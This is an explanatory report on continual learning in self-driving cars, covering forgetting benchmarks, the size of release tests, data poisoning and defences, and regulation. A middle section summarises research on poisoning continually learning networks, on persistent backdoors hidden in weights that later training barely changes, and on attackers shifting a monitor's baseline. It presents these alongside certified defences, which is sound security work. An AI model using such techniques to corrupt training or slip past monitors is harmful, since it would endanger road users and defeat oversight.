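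The first part is the change already present just after the planner trains on each group. The second is the change caused by later updates, which equals 6/7 of backward transfer. If a planner scores 0.80 on a group before any update, 0.60 just after training on it and 0.60 at the end, its backward transfer on that group is zero, although its score has fallen by a quarter.

This table applies the split to the first run of each method. PlanTF's deployed checkpoint scored 0.528 and Diffusion Planner's scored 0.823.

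| Planner and method | Final score | Change right after learning | Change from later updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PlanTF, full fine-tuning | 0.258 | −0.234 | −0.036 |
| PlanTF, adapters | 0.378 | −0.171 | +0.021 |
| PlanTF, adapters with replay | 0.454 | −0.098 | +0.024 |
| PlanTF, adapters with projection | 0.406 | −0.086 | −0.036 |
| Diffusion Planner, full fine-tuning | 0.538 | −0.092 | −0.194 |
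| Diffusion Planner, adapters | 0.318 | −0.062 | −0.443 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters with replay | 0.828 | +0.008 | −0.003 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters with projection | 0.832 | +0.003 | +0.006 |

Most of the drop in PlanTF's score was already present when it finished learning each group. Over all 12 runs, its average score fell by 0.135, while backward transfer was −0.007, too small to distinguish from zero. An engineer who looked only at backward transfer would conclude that PlanTF had forgotten nothing.

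A stable average can also hide many individual changes. Li and colleagues compared PlanTF just after it learned each group with the final version, and found that the final version had lost 116 passes and gained 117. To pass, the car must cause no collision, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make a minimum amount of progress. Some of these changes are chance, since two runs that differed only in random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios.

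### Better predictions, worse driving

After updates, PlanTF's planned paths were closer to the recorded ones than the deployed checkpoint's in 6 of 12 open-loop runs, but it scored lower than that checkpoint in all 12 when driving in closed-loop simulation. With replay, its average open-loop error improved from 3.56 to 3.03 metres in the first run, while its closed-loop score dropped from 0.528 to 0.454.

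The two tests can disagree because errors in an open-loop test don't carry over from one step to the next. Suppose a planner steers the car 10 centimetres too far left every second. The open-loop test starts again from the recorded position each second, so the error is 10 centimetres each time. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives on from wherever it has taken the car, so the car is 2 metres off after 20 seconds.

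A company that released every PlanTF version with a lower open-loop error would have approved those six runs. Each failed 7 to 12 of the 32 scenarios that the deployed checkpoint had passed, and passed only 2 to 8 of the 24 that the checkpoint had failed. Open-loop error is still useful as a warning, because it rose sharply in every run where Diffusion Planner collapsed.

### One bad update

Almost all of Diffusion Planner's forgetting with plain adapters came from one update, on standing in traffic. In the first run this update came last and accounted for 92% of the negative backward transfer in the closed-loop score. When it came first, later updates repaired most of the damage, and the final score was 0.776. When it came fourth, in a third ordering, the open-loop error jumped to 12.6 metres, then returned to 3.7 metres after the next update.

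How useful replay appeared therefore depended largely on the order of the groups. Replay can provably increase forgetting in some settings, but here it prevented the collapse whenever it had stored examples to replay. It finished 0.51 and 0.46 ahead of plain adapters in the two forward runs, but only 0.01 ahead in the reverse run. It could not help with the first group because its memory was still empty.

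If a company releases every version to its fleet, every version has to perform well, not only the last. In the third order, the fourth release would have been terrible even though the seventh was fine. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst version's score and the average across all versions along with the final score.

### Could the tests have missed an improvement?

The original panel of 56 scenarios could easily have missed a small improvement. A statistical test on that panel has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change is about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. The researchers extended the panel to 720 scenarios, 630 of them from the seven groups, and retested the final version from the first run of each method. All eight final versions scored below their deployed checkpoints. Diffusion Planner with replay, which had seemed unharmed, scored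 0.820, compared with 0.851 before the updates. These scores are point estimates, and the larger panel is not an independent test because the extra scenarios come from the same pool of logs.

Another 18 runs used LoRA, which also trains a small number of added weights. Four of them finished above the deployed checkpoint, by at most 0.022, which is well within the noise of the small panel.

Training on the groups in sequence explains much of the damage, but not why the updates brought no gain. When trained on all seven groups together, PlanTF with full fine-tuning scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 in sequence, and Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822, compared with 0.318. Neither scored higher than its deployed checkpoint. One likely reason is that the planners learned to imitate recorded paths, which is what the open-loop test measures. Joint training reduced PlanTF's open-loop error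 to as little as 2.95 metres but did not improve its driving.

The choice of new data probably matters too. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes training on simulated near misses as well as failures, and reports a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance at the university's Mcity test track. A car can learn from near misses what to do when something is about to go wrong, which it can seldom learn from ordinary logs. Updates can therefore help, although a car that is safer overall may still fail in new ways.

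ContinualDrive doesn't show how planners cope with real change over time, because Li and colleagues created its updates by dividing up existing logs, with no data from a deployed fleet and no chronological order. The group labels also describe the data only loosely. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples show the named situation, and the group for pick-up and drop-off areas trains only on car parks.

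The training recipe may have made the results worse. Diffusion Planner's official weights are averages over many training steps, but the researchers did not average weights during the updates, which they say may have contributed to the collapse. They also kept the last version from each round of training without checking whether an earlier one drove better. None of the methods replayed the data used to train the deployed checkpoint. A company would normally still have that data, so replaying it seems the most obvious thing to try next.

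### Letting the new policy drive only where it looks better

A car can also keep its old driving policy and use a learned one only when the learned one is probably better. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, use the learned policy only when the rule-based policy seems to have difficulty with the situation and confidence in the learned policy is high.

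Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, developed the idea into a method with "guaranteed continuous improvement", which means that more training always improves performance or leaves it unchanged. A related paper from the same group gives a confidence rule in full. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, train several networks to predict the total future reward of an action. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on a different random resample of the recorded drives. In situation s, confidence in the learned policy is

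$$P(s) = \frac{\text{number of networks that rate the learned action above the baseline's}}{\text{number of networks}}.$$

The learned policy acts only if P(s) exceeds a chosen threshold, the average predicted reward is at least as high as the baseline's, and the training data contain enough similar cases. Otherwise, the baseline drives. Suppose there are ten networks and a threshold of 0.8. In a familiar left turn, nine networks rate the learned action higher, so the car takes it. In an unusual left turn, only six do, so the car follows the baseline. As data accumulate, the networks tend to agree more often, and the learned policy drives in more situations.

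In simulated left turns across oncoming traffic, the combination outperformed the baseline even when the learned policy had little training, and improved with more data. Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested their own method in simulation and on an experimental car. The method matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of training. They also demonstrated it on the car at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. Tsinghua University reported that performance kept improving as the cars drove further and collected more data.

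The guarantee holds only if the confidence estimates are right. Agreement between networks is only rough evidence of this, because they have the same structure and learn from overlapping data. If all the recorded drives took place on dry roads, the networks may agree on an action that is dangerous on a wet one. The count of similar cases helps only if the car's description of the situation includes the state of the road. Road tests can't confirm that the estimates are right either, because a test car seldom meets the rare situations in which they are most likely to be wrong.

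Another approach is to decide once, before an update, whether to adopt the new policy everywhere. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) accept a new policy only if a lower confidence limit on its performance is at least as high as the estimated performance of the current policy. They compute that limit from drives already made with the current policy, so the new policy doesn't have to drive first.

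They do this by giving more weight to drives that the candidate would have been more likely than the current policy to produce. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely to choose the recorded action at each step, a drive of 20 steps gets a weight of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and a drive of 100 steps gets about 83 million. A few long drives can then dominate the estimate, which makes the confidence limit unreliable. The approach therefore works best for short manoeuvres and small policy changes.

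Hu and colleagues' planner earned 44.7% more reward than a planner trained by PPO when another car suddenly cut in, and 108.2% more in emergency braking. These figures compare two training methods and don't measure how often the acceptance rule would let a worse policy through.

### What about perception?

Updates to perception can also cause forgetting, but much depends on the network and what it learned beforehand. *CLAD* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark built from 20,000 labelled dashboard-camera images taken in four Chinese cities. In one test, a network learns to recognise six kinds of road user, such as pedestrians and trucks, from images of three days and three nights. The images are shown in their original order, which makes the test more realistic in that respect than ContinualDrive. Average accuracy over the classes was 36.8% with plain training and 53.5%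 with a balanced replay memory of 1,000 examples. The best of 49 teams in a competition reached 68.6%, also with replay.

The second test is to find objects in whole images, first on city streets in clear weather, then on motorways, at night and in rain. Plain training reached an average precision of 59.8. The winning team reached 74.7, largely because it replaced its convolutional network with a bigger transformer, which cut forgetting from 14.3 points to 1.7. The third-placed team scored 59.0, slightly below plain training.

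Verwimp and colleagues also criticised backward transfer, because a model can score higher on it by doing badly on a task just after learning it. They would prefer to measure accuracy continuously and penalise sudden drops, which would have detected the bad release in the middle of ContinualDrive's third order.

Later papers used the same images to study other problems. *Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models for Imbalanced Autonomous Driving* (2024) addresses learning without stored examples when some classes are rare. *AR-TTA* (2023) tested methods that adapt a network without labels while it is in use. Across both artificial image changes and the CLAD stream, only the paper's own method consistently did better than a network that never changed, so the existing version was hard to improve on, as it was with planners.

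### How many scenarios does a release test need?

To be 95% confident that an update raises the failure rate by less than one percentage point, a company can run both versions on the same independent scenarios and count new failures, which are scenarios the old version passes and the new one fails. If there are none, 299 scenarios are enough, because a true new-failure rate of 1% would produce none in 299 scenarios less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495). If there is one, the company needs 473 scenarios in total.

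Larger updates usually cause some new failures and fix some old ones. The test then has to show that the difference between the two is small. Let f be the share of scenarios in which the two versions have different outcomes, and m the largest acceptable rise in failures. If the update actually leaves the failure rate unchanged, the number of scenarios that gives it an 80% chance of passing the test is about

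$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\, f}{m^2} = \frac{6.18\, f}{m^2}.$$

The first number in the brackets sets the 95% confidence and the second sets the 80% chance of passing. For m = 0.01, the results are:

| Scenarios with different outcomes | Scenarios needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | about 620 |
| 5% | about 3,100 |
| 25% | about 15,500 |

ContinualDrive's results suggest which row of the table applies. In the first run with replay, outcomes changed in 3 of 56 scenarios for Diffusion Planner (5%) and in 14 of 56 for PlanTF (25%). A panel of 56 scenarios is far too small to tell whether an update made the software better or worse, since a single new failure raises the failure rate by 1.8 points. Even 630 scenarios are too few for updates like these.

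Both versions should drive the same scenarios. If the company tested them on separate sets and each version failed 11% of the time, it would need about 12,000 scenarios per version. Scenarios from the same drive also provide less information than independent ones. ContinualDrive's extended panel has 720 scenarios from 271 drive logs, or about 2.7 per log. If outcomes within a log have a correlation of 0.3, the number of shared scenarios needed rises from 3,100 to about 4,600.

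A one-point limit on the overall failure rate allows a large rise in one kind of situation. If scenarios are divided into seven equally common groups, the failure rate in the group with pedestrians could rise by seven points while the average rises by one. To rule out a one-point rise in each group separately, a company would need about 3,100 scenarios per group, or 21,700 in all. For a car that fails only one scenario in a thousand, a one-point rise would mean eleven times as many failures, so the limit would have to be much stricter.

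Repeated testing weakens the promise too. If engineers test 20 candidates that are each one point worse, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, assuming the tests are independent. Small losses can also add up over successive releases, as they can with COLD, so engineers should compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as the latest one.

A simulation test, like a test on held-out frames, can take place before anyone installs the update, but it covers only the kinds of situation in the test set, and only as well as the simulator represents them.

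### What recall reports reveal

Some faults appear only when the whole software release runs on the car. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after an update to its Full Self-Driving beta caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator, Tesla traced the fault to a communication failure between two onboard chips. The fault did not involve forgetting, and a simulator that tests only the planner would probably have missed it.

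Updates also fix faults. In February 2024, Waymo recalled the software on 444 of its driverless cars because two of them had hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed. According to Waymo, the software had wrongly predicted how the truck would move, and the whole fleet had received a corrected version by 12 January, a month before the recall.

Recall reports describe the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy. They are a poor basis for estimating how often retraining makes a fleet's software worse, because they omit updates that a company rejects in testing and small declines that nobody notices.

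## Can an attacker use the learning process itself?

The faults in those recall reports were accidents, but someone could also cause a bad update on purpose. Anyone who can influence what a car's sensors record can influence the car's next version, so the system stays open to attack for as long as it keeps learning. An attacker can tamper with a fixed model's data only before engineers finish training, whereas a fleet that gets a new version every week for five years offers 260 opportunities.

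An attacker can feed a model false data to corrupt what it learns, which security researchers call data poisoning. The data could come from a hacked car, a contractor who labels images, or a roadside object filmed by thousands of cars that have not been hacked. The attacker may want the model to forget an old task, fail at a new one, or learn a backdoor, which is a hidden response that a particular object or pattern triggers in a model that otherwise behaves normally. An attacker can also slowly shift what a monitor treats as normal, so that it misses a real problem later.

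### Damage that outlasts the attack

An attacker with access to the data for only one task can do lasting damage. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can't see the model or the data for any other task. In one test, an image classifier learned ten kinds of object, two at a time, without storing old examples. The researchers degraded every training image of one kind of object in the third pair, which was 10% of all the data. The network could then learn to recognise the degradation instead of the object.

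After the network trained on two more pairs with clean data, its accuracy on the first two pairs was 44%, compared with 62% without the attack. Its accuracy on the last two was 50%, compared with 64%. When a network trained on all ten objects together, the same altered images changed its accuracy on the other pairs by less than one percentage point.

Engineers could easily miss such an attack because they normally validate on a held-out part of the new data, which is degraded too. Pawlak and colleagues therefore built a detector that measures how strongly a new task changes the network's internal features. It caught 80% of the attacks that altered a whole task and 60% of those that altered half of its classes. But only 8% of the tasks in the test were poisoned, and the detector's overall accuracy was 92.3% for the first kind of attack and 86.2% for the second. These figures imply that about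 half of its alarms in the first case and two-thirds in the second were false, and each false alarm would discard a clean update.

The attack was much less effective when 20% of the images in the affected classes stayed clean, so it would be hard to carry out against a fleet, where the data comes from thousands of cars. A company that buys all its data for a new city from one contractor is more exposed.

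False data can also harm tasks that the model has yet to learn. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, trained a network on the ten handwritten digits one at a time, with replay. False data in the first task cut accuracy on the last by 60 points, although the other nine tasks were clean. The attacker controlled the first task's entire training set and already had data from the last task. Subtler changes to fewer than half of a task's images had mixed effects on the next task, sometimes raising accuracy. A fleet update rarely consists of a single class from a single source, so the large losses are weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve on the road.

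Backdoors are harder to notice because ordinary accuracy hardly changes. Continual learning offers some natural protection, since later training tends to overwrite a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) found that ordinary backdoors failed after two or three new tasks. They then built one that lasts by placing it in weights that later training barely changes. Their attacker controlled the training for one task and altered 5% of that task's images. Over sequences of up to ten tasks, the backdoor worked about 90% of the time on average, and average accuracy on normal images fell by at most about 5%. With an everyday object as the trigger, it worked on 82% to 86% of photographs.

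A method that protects important weights, such as EWC, could therefore also protect whatever an attacker has hidden in them. But the backdoor lasted about as well with replay methods.

Planting this backdoor requires control over training, so an attacker could not do it from the roadside. The risk is more realistic for a company that builds on a pretrained model from an untrusted source. The tests used small image classifiers, but *Abstract Gradient Training* cites work from 2022 in which researchers put a backdoor into lane-detection systems.

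### How far can a few altered examples move a model?

Engineers can limit the effect of altered data by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote. Levine and Feizi introduced a version of this method for false labels in 2021. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) explains that one altered label then affects only one of the models.

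Suppose 50 models, each trained on a separate fiftieth of the data, vote on a frame, and 38 detect a pedestrian. Each altered training example can change at most one model's vote, so whichever 12 examples an attacker alters, the majority will still detect the pedestrian, by at least 26 votes to 24. The drawback is that this requires 50 models, and each learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to dependent data, such as successive video frames, provided that no item affects which part another item goes into. A company could therefore group the data by car, so that 12 hacked cars could change at most 12 votes, even if they sent millions of false frames. If each car's data always go to the same model, this limit also holds over any number of updates, as long as no more than 12 cars are hacked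 in total. It doesn't cover an altered road sign filmed by cars from every group. Grouping the data by place would limit the sign's effect, but not that of a hacked car that drives everywhere.

Other certificates work with a single model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes an interval for each weight that contains every value an attacker could cause, then bounds the harm that any weights within those intervals could do. Suppose each training step averages over 1,000 examples, and engineers cap each example's push on a weight at 1 in either direction. Ten altered examples can then change the average push by at most 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves by at most an extra 0.0002 in that step. In the next step, the changed weights can also alter the pushes from the unaltered examples, so the intervals can widen by more than 0.0002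 per step.

Such intervals can include settings that no attack could produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this with an exact search over possible attacks on ordinary training. These searches can take exponentially longer as the problem grows, so they are unlikely to work for a perception network soon.

If the cars train on board and send in weight changes instead of images, the company can combine the changes in a way that limits the influence of hacked cars. With a plain average over 100 cars, one hacked car can move a weight by any amount by sending a large enough number. A trimmed average discards the ten highest and ten lowest values for each weight before averaging. If at most ten cars are hacked, the result always lies within the range of values sent by the other cars.

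Robust averaging has a serious drawback for a fleet that is supposed to learn about new conditions, because it can't distinguish a car with rare experience from a hacked one. If only three of the 100 cars have driven in snow, and their changes differ from the other cars', the trimmed average discards what they learned.

### Small effects over many updates

A limit on the harm from one update says little about the harm from fifty. Suppose an attack on one update can raise a model's error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, and the attacker repeats it every time. The total depends on what later training does to the earlier damage:

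| Effect of each update on earlier damage | Limit after 10 updates | Limit after 50 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs 10% of it | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Leaves it unchanged | 2.0 points | 10 points |
| Amplifies it by 10% | 3.2 points | No useful limit |

In the last case, the formula gives 233 points. The stability bounds for neural networks allow this kind of amplification, so a per-update certificate isn't enough for these networks.

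For a simple monitor, the total can be worked out exactly. Suppose it keeps a running average of some reading and accepts any new reading within a distance R of that average. After each one, it moves the average a fraction η of the way towards the new reading. An attacker controls a share ν of the readings and always places them as far to one side as the monitor accepts. If D is how far the average has moved from its honest value, the expected change per reading is

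$$\eta\,\big[\nu R - (1-\nu)D\big].$$

The average stops moving when the two terms cancel, at D = νR/(1 − ν). *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) gives the same limit for an optimal attack.

With R = 10, an attacker who controls 5% of the readings can shift the average by about 0.5, and one who controls 20% can shift it by 2.5, no matter how long the attack lasts. But if the attacker controls all the readings and η is 0.01, the average moves by 0.1 per reading without limit. A monitor that learns from a whole fleet is therefore much safer than one that learns from a single car, where one hacked sensor may supply every reading. The same applies to drift detectors that keep updating their baseline.

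In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts the attack in response. They certify an upper limit on the average loss such an attacker can cause in the long run. In their tests with linear image classifiers, the attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the examples, and every attack they tried caused less loss than this limit. However, the limit holds only if the rest of the data keeps the same distribution throughout, which can't be assumed for a car that keeps learning.

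In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study which attacks on a long sequence of tasks can be withstood by methods that penalise changes to the weights. The result depends on how often the attacker strikes. If the attacker alters a fixed share of all tasks and can shift the data in a consistent direction, no such method can guarantee that the model converges to the right answer, because the false shifts look statistically the same as real changes in the world.

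If the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed, a defence is possible. A large change in the weights is ambiguous, because it may come from an attack or from a good update that repairs earlier damage. Hu and Duan therefore compare the last two updates in a way that cancels the effect of everything before them. If the result is unusually large, the learner discards both updates. For linear regression with one true set of weights and false labels only, they prove that the remaining error is at most of order

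$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\,T},$$

where K of the T tasks are poisoned and ε is the accepted probability of ever flagging an honest pair. For the same ε, ten attacks in 100 tasks give K²/T = 1, and ten in 1,000 give 0.1. A hundred attacks in 1,000 tasks give 10, so the bound gets worse over time if the attacker keeps striking one task in ten.

In experiments where 10 of 100 tasks were poisoned, the defence detected every attack. When only the last layer of a pretrained network was learning, accuracy stayed close to its level in a run without attacks. Accuracy alone gave no clear sign of the attacks.

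A guarantee can also cover attacks up to a certain duration instead of up to a certain amount of altered data. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) argues that this suits cases where attackers can easily add more false samples. If each of the 50 voting models trained on a different month of data, a three-month attack could change at most three votes. The company would need timestamps that an attacker can't forge, and a patient attacker could still spread the attack over years.

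### What a certified weight region leaves open

A locally invariant domain is a certified region of weight settings that protects performance on the old task whatever the new data contains. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues leave the new task out of that guarantee because its data may be malicious. A car that learned to drive in Lyon and then trained on poisoned data from Leeds would keep its certified accuracy in Lyon but might be useless in Leeds.

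Even in Lyon, an attacker could fit a backdoor inside the region without breaking the guarantee, because the test frames don't contain the backdoor's trigger.

The attacker can also use up the errors that the certificate allows. Suppose 1,940 of 2,000 test frames pass the check, for a certified accuracy of 97%. An update could make the detector get the other 60 wrong. If those 60 include all 50 test frames with cyclists, the detector could stop detecting cyclists entirely and still meet its guarantee. Engineers can look for this in advance, because they know which frames failed the check.

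The timing of the poisoning also matters. If the data for Leeds are already poisoned when engineers compute a region for that city, the test frames may carry the same false labels. The certificate would then guarantee the wrong behaviour, and later updates inside the region could not correct it.

### Is replay memory a clean reference or a target?

Replay memory helps against attacks if it is clean. In tests by Pawlak and colleagues, storing clean old examples counteracted the attack because it made sequential training more like training on everything at once, but they call it unrealistic to assume that all the stored examples are clean. Hu and Duan found that a replay method coped better than EWC when attacks were rare, but considerably worse when the attacker frequently added carefully chosen noise. Once false examples enter the memory, the model may train on them again with every update.

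An attacker can also misuse the memory without adding false data. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) shows that an insider who influences only which stored examples the model replays can cut a standard method's final accuracy from 50% to 29%, while staying within set limits on how far the mix of classes may shift.

A sensible compromise is to keep a replay memory, which can take in new data from the fleet, and a smaller, separate reference set, which engineers would use to test every update. The reference set would come only from the company's own test cars, and people who have no part in training would check its labels. It would still need new frames whenever a city rebuilds a junction, and each addition would give an attacker another opportunity, though a much smaller one than a stream from the whole fleet.

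## What do regulators and standards allow?

Regulators let companies change the software of released cars and robots, but the rules are written for separate versions that engineers test before installation. A car that updates its own weights while driving fits none of the main regimes well. The rules mostly require tests, documents and monitoring. A mathematical guarantee can support a company's case, but none of them requires one.

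### Updates to approved cars

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, a process called type approval. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers later changes to the software. It requires the maker to run an audited system for managing updates. According to Driving Vision News' *Managing software updates for smart lights* (2026), the maker must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those systems have type approval, and whether they still meet their requirements. The maker must also confirm that the update passed verification and validation. The regulation doesn't set the number of test scenarios or a limit on how much failures may rise.

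ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024) explains India's rules on software updates. A maker can install a simple bug fix without contacting the authority, as long as the process is safe and documented. If an update may affect whether an approved system still complies, the maker must first seek an extension or a new certificate.

The maker decides which of these cases applies. That works for conventional software, where engineers can trace which functions use a changed line of code. But retraining a pedestrian detector can change every weight, and engineers can't tell which situations are unaffected just by looking at the changed weights.

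According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the EU has applied the rules since July 2026 to new complete vehicles whose makers send out updates that affect approved characteristics.

Onboard learning is a poor fit for Regulation 156, which defines an update as a package that moves software to a new version. The maker has to keep a register of versions, with data such as digital fingerprints that reveal any alteration. Changing even one of a model's weights changes the fingerprint, so if 10,000 cars each learned on board, the maker would soon have 10,000 unregistered versions. The regulation doesn't explicitly forbid onboard learning, but it is hard to see how a maker could document it.

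### New rules for cars that drive themselves

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). For countries that use type approval, the rules are UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

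The rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Parallel rules for countries such as the United States, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), require the maker to test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to keep monitoring and reporting after release.

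A safety case rests on tests of a particular version of the system. If the maker retrains a car's pedestrian detector, the old test results no longer directly support the claims about it. Engineers have to work out which claims the change affects and collect new evidence for them.

Monitoring after release is difficult because crashes are too rare to show quickly whether an update made a car less safe. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on earlier warning signs, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A carmaker could track such a measure before and after an update, though it would reveal little about pedestrians the car never detected.

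Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. A British paper from September lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment. Japan has proposed studying whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own requirements.

The United States does not approve cars before sale. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that makers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, that those standards don't explicitly address fully driverless systems, and that the states decide who may operate these systems. A maker can therefore release a retrained detector without asking NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, though NHTSA can demand a recall if the software turns out to be defective. The US helped write the global rules, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical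 Regulation* (2026) notes that a country can still decide it cannot incorporate them.

### Does the EU AI Act reach cars and robots?

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loop. For example, if a detector that learns from its own detections misses cyclists, it labels those frames as empty and then trains on the false labels.

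After a substantial modification, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment.

These articles don't apply directly to cars, because the Act lists vehicle laws in Section B of its first annex, and only a few of its articles apply to products covered by the laws in that section. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery, including industrial robots, to the same section. The European Commission now has to add matching requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It also has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles.

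The feedback-loop rule is among the requirements that carry over. The exemption for planned changes does not carry over, but the machinery law has a similar one. That law, which applies from January 2027, also bars changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes made while the machine is learning. An obvious way to comply is to use a safety filter that does not learn.

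Some robots remain under the full Act. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the high-risk rules will apply to surgical robots from 2 August 2028. A model already on sale before that date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives its maker a reason to avoid large improvements.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest towards approving updates in advance. A maker of AI-based medical devices can include a predetermined change control plan when it first applies for approval. The plan sets out the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Changes that the plan covers need no new application, but others may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance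 on AI for Medical Devices*).

For example, a company whose software finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed test set. If a retrained version finds only 90%, the company can't release it under the plan. The FDA approves this rule in advance, and engineers test every version against it.

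Such a plan needs a fixed reference, because small losses can add up over successive releases. US law guards against a related problem when a maker seeks clearance for a later device by comparing it with an existing one. The maker must use the existing device's version from before any changes under the plan.

Aviation is stricter. The 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that engineers train before approval and then freeze. EASA (2026) consulted on a new draft that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. Engineers can train a reinforcement learning policy in a simulator and freeze it before approval, so this addition need not mean learning in flight. EASA is also turning its framework into rules. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes a first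 proposal on trustworthy AI and a second, planned for 2026, that would apply it to particular areas of aviation.

### What the engineering standards ask for

Engineering standards address some of what the laws leave open. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, evidence about the training and test data, test results, and an argument that connects them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also calls for a safety case, along with indicators that show during operation whether the safety case's assumptions are failing. Neither standard sets a general pass mark for a detector.

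*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which draws on another standard, ISO/TS 5083, lists four steps a company should take after a change: assess the impact, rerun old tests to look for new faults, verify and validate the system again, and update the safety case. The list doesn't specify how many tests are enough, but the earlier calculation for release tests can help answer that.

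Industrial robots follow ISO 10218, revised in 2025, which relies on safety functions such as speed limits and protective stops. The control hardware behind such a function must commonly average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without such a failure, or 342 years for one robot. Engineers normally build these functions from simple, well-understood parts instead and let the learned controller work within the limits.

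This division makes updates much easier, because retraining the controller leaves the safety functions unchanged. The advantage disappears if a robot needs a learned detector to trigger a stop, since retraining that detector changes the safety function.

### A pedestrian detector retrained for snow

Suppose a European company has approval for an automated car under Regulation 185, and its engineers retrain the car's detector because it misses too many pedestrians in snow. Under the UN rules, the company has to record which approved systems the update may affect, show that the new version detects pedestrians in snow and hasn't become worse elsewhere, and revise the safety case. The update could affect whether the car still complies, so the company would probably need an extension from the approval authority before installing it. If the original approval excluded snow, the company would almost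 certainly need one.

Suppose a regulator used the FDA's approach for cars. The company would have described the snow update in its first application, along with the test data and the pass mark. It might have promised to release the new version only if it missed at most five pedestrians in 1,100 independent snowy frames with one pedestrian each. That result would put the true miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The plan would also need a similar test for each older condition, always comparing the update with the first approved version. When winter came, the company could run the tests and, if the update passed, release it without waiting for the regulator.

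The limit of 1% is a mathematical guarantee, and assessors in either system could reasonably accept it as evidence if the frames represent the snow the cars will meet. A certified region of weights would suit the advance plan well because it covers updates that nobody has made yet. But it would be evidence only about the old conditions, and it is not yet available for a whole perception network.

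Long-run guarantees, such as bounds on dynamic regret or the guarantees of adaptive conformal prediction, would be of little use to an assessor judging a single version. A safety filter is better evidence, but only if it can detect pedestrians without relying on the retrained detector.

### Does every version need a full retest?

Waiting for approval can lead to deaths if the new version is better. Suppose the old detector misses 4% of pedestrians in snow and the new one misses 1%. If approval takes three months, the winter may be over before the cars get the update. For every 10,000 pedestrians the fleet meets in snow during that time, the old detector misses 300 more than the new one would. Most of these misses won't lead to a collision, but a few might. Regulators ask for evidence that the change is safe, and they can easily overlook the harm from keeping the old version.

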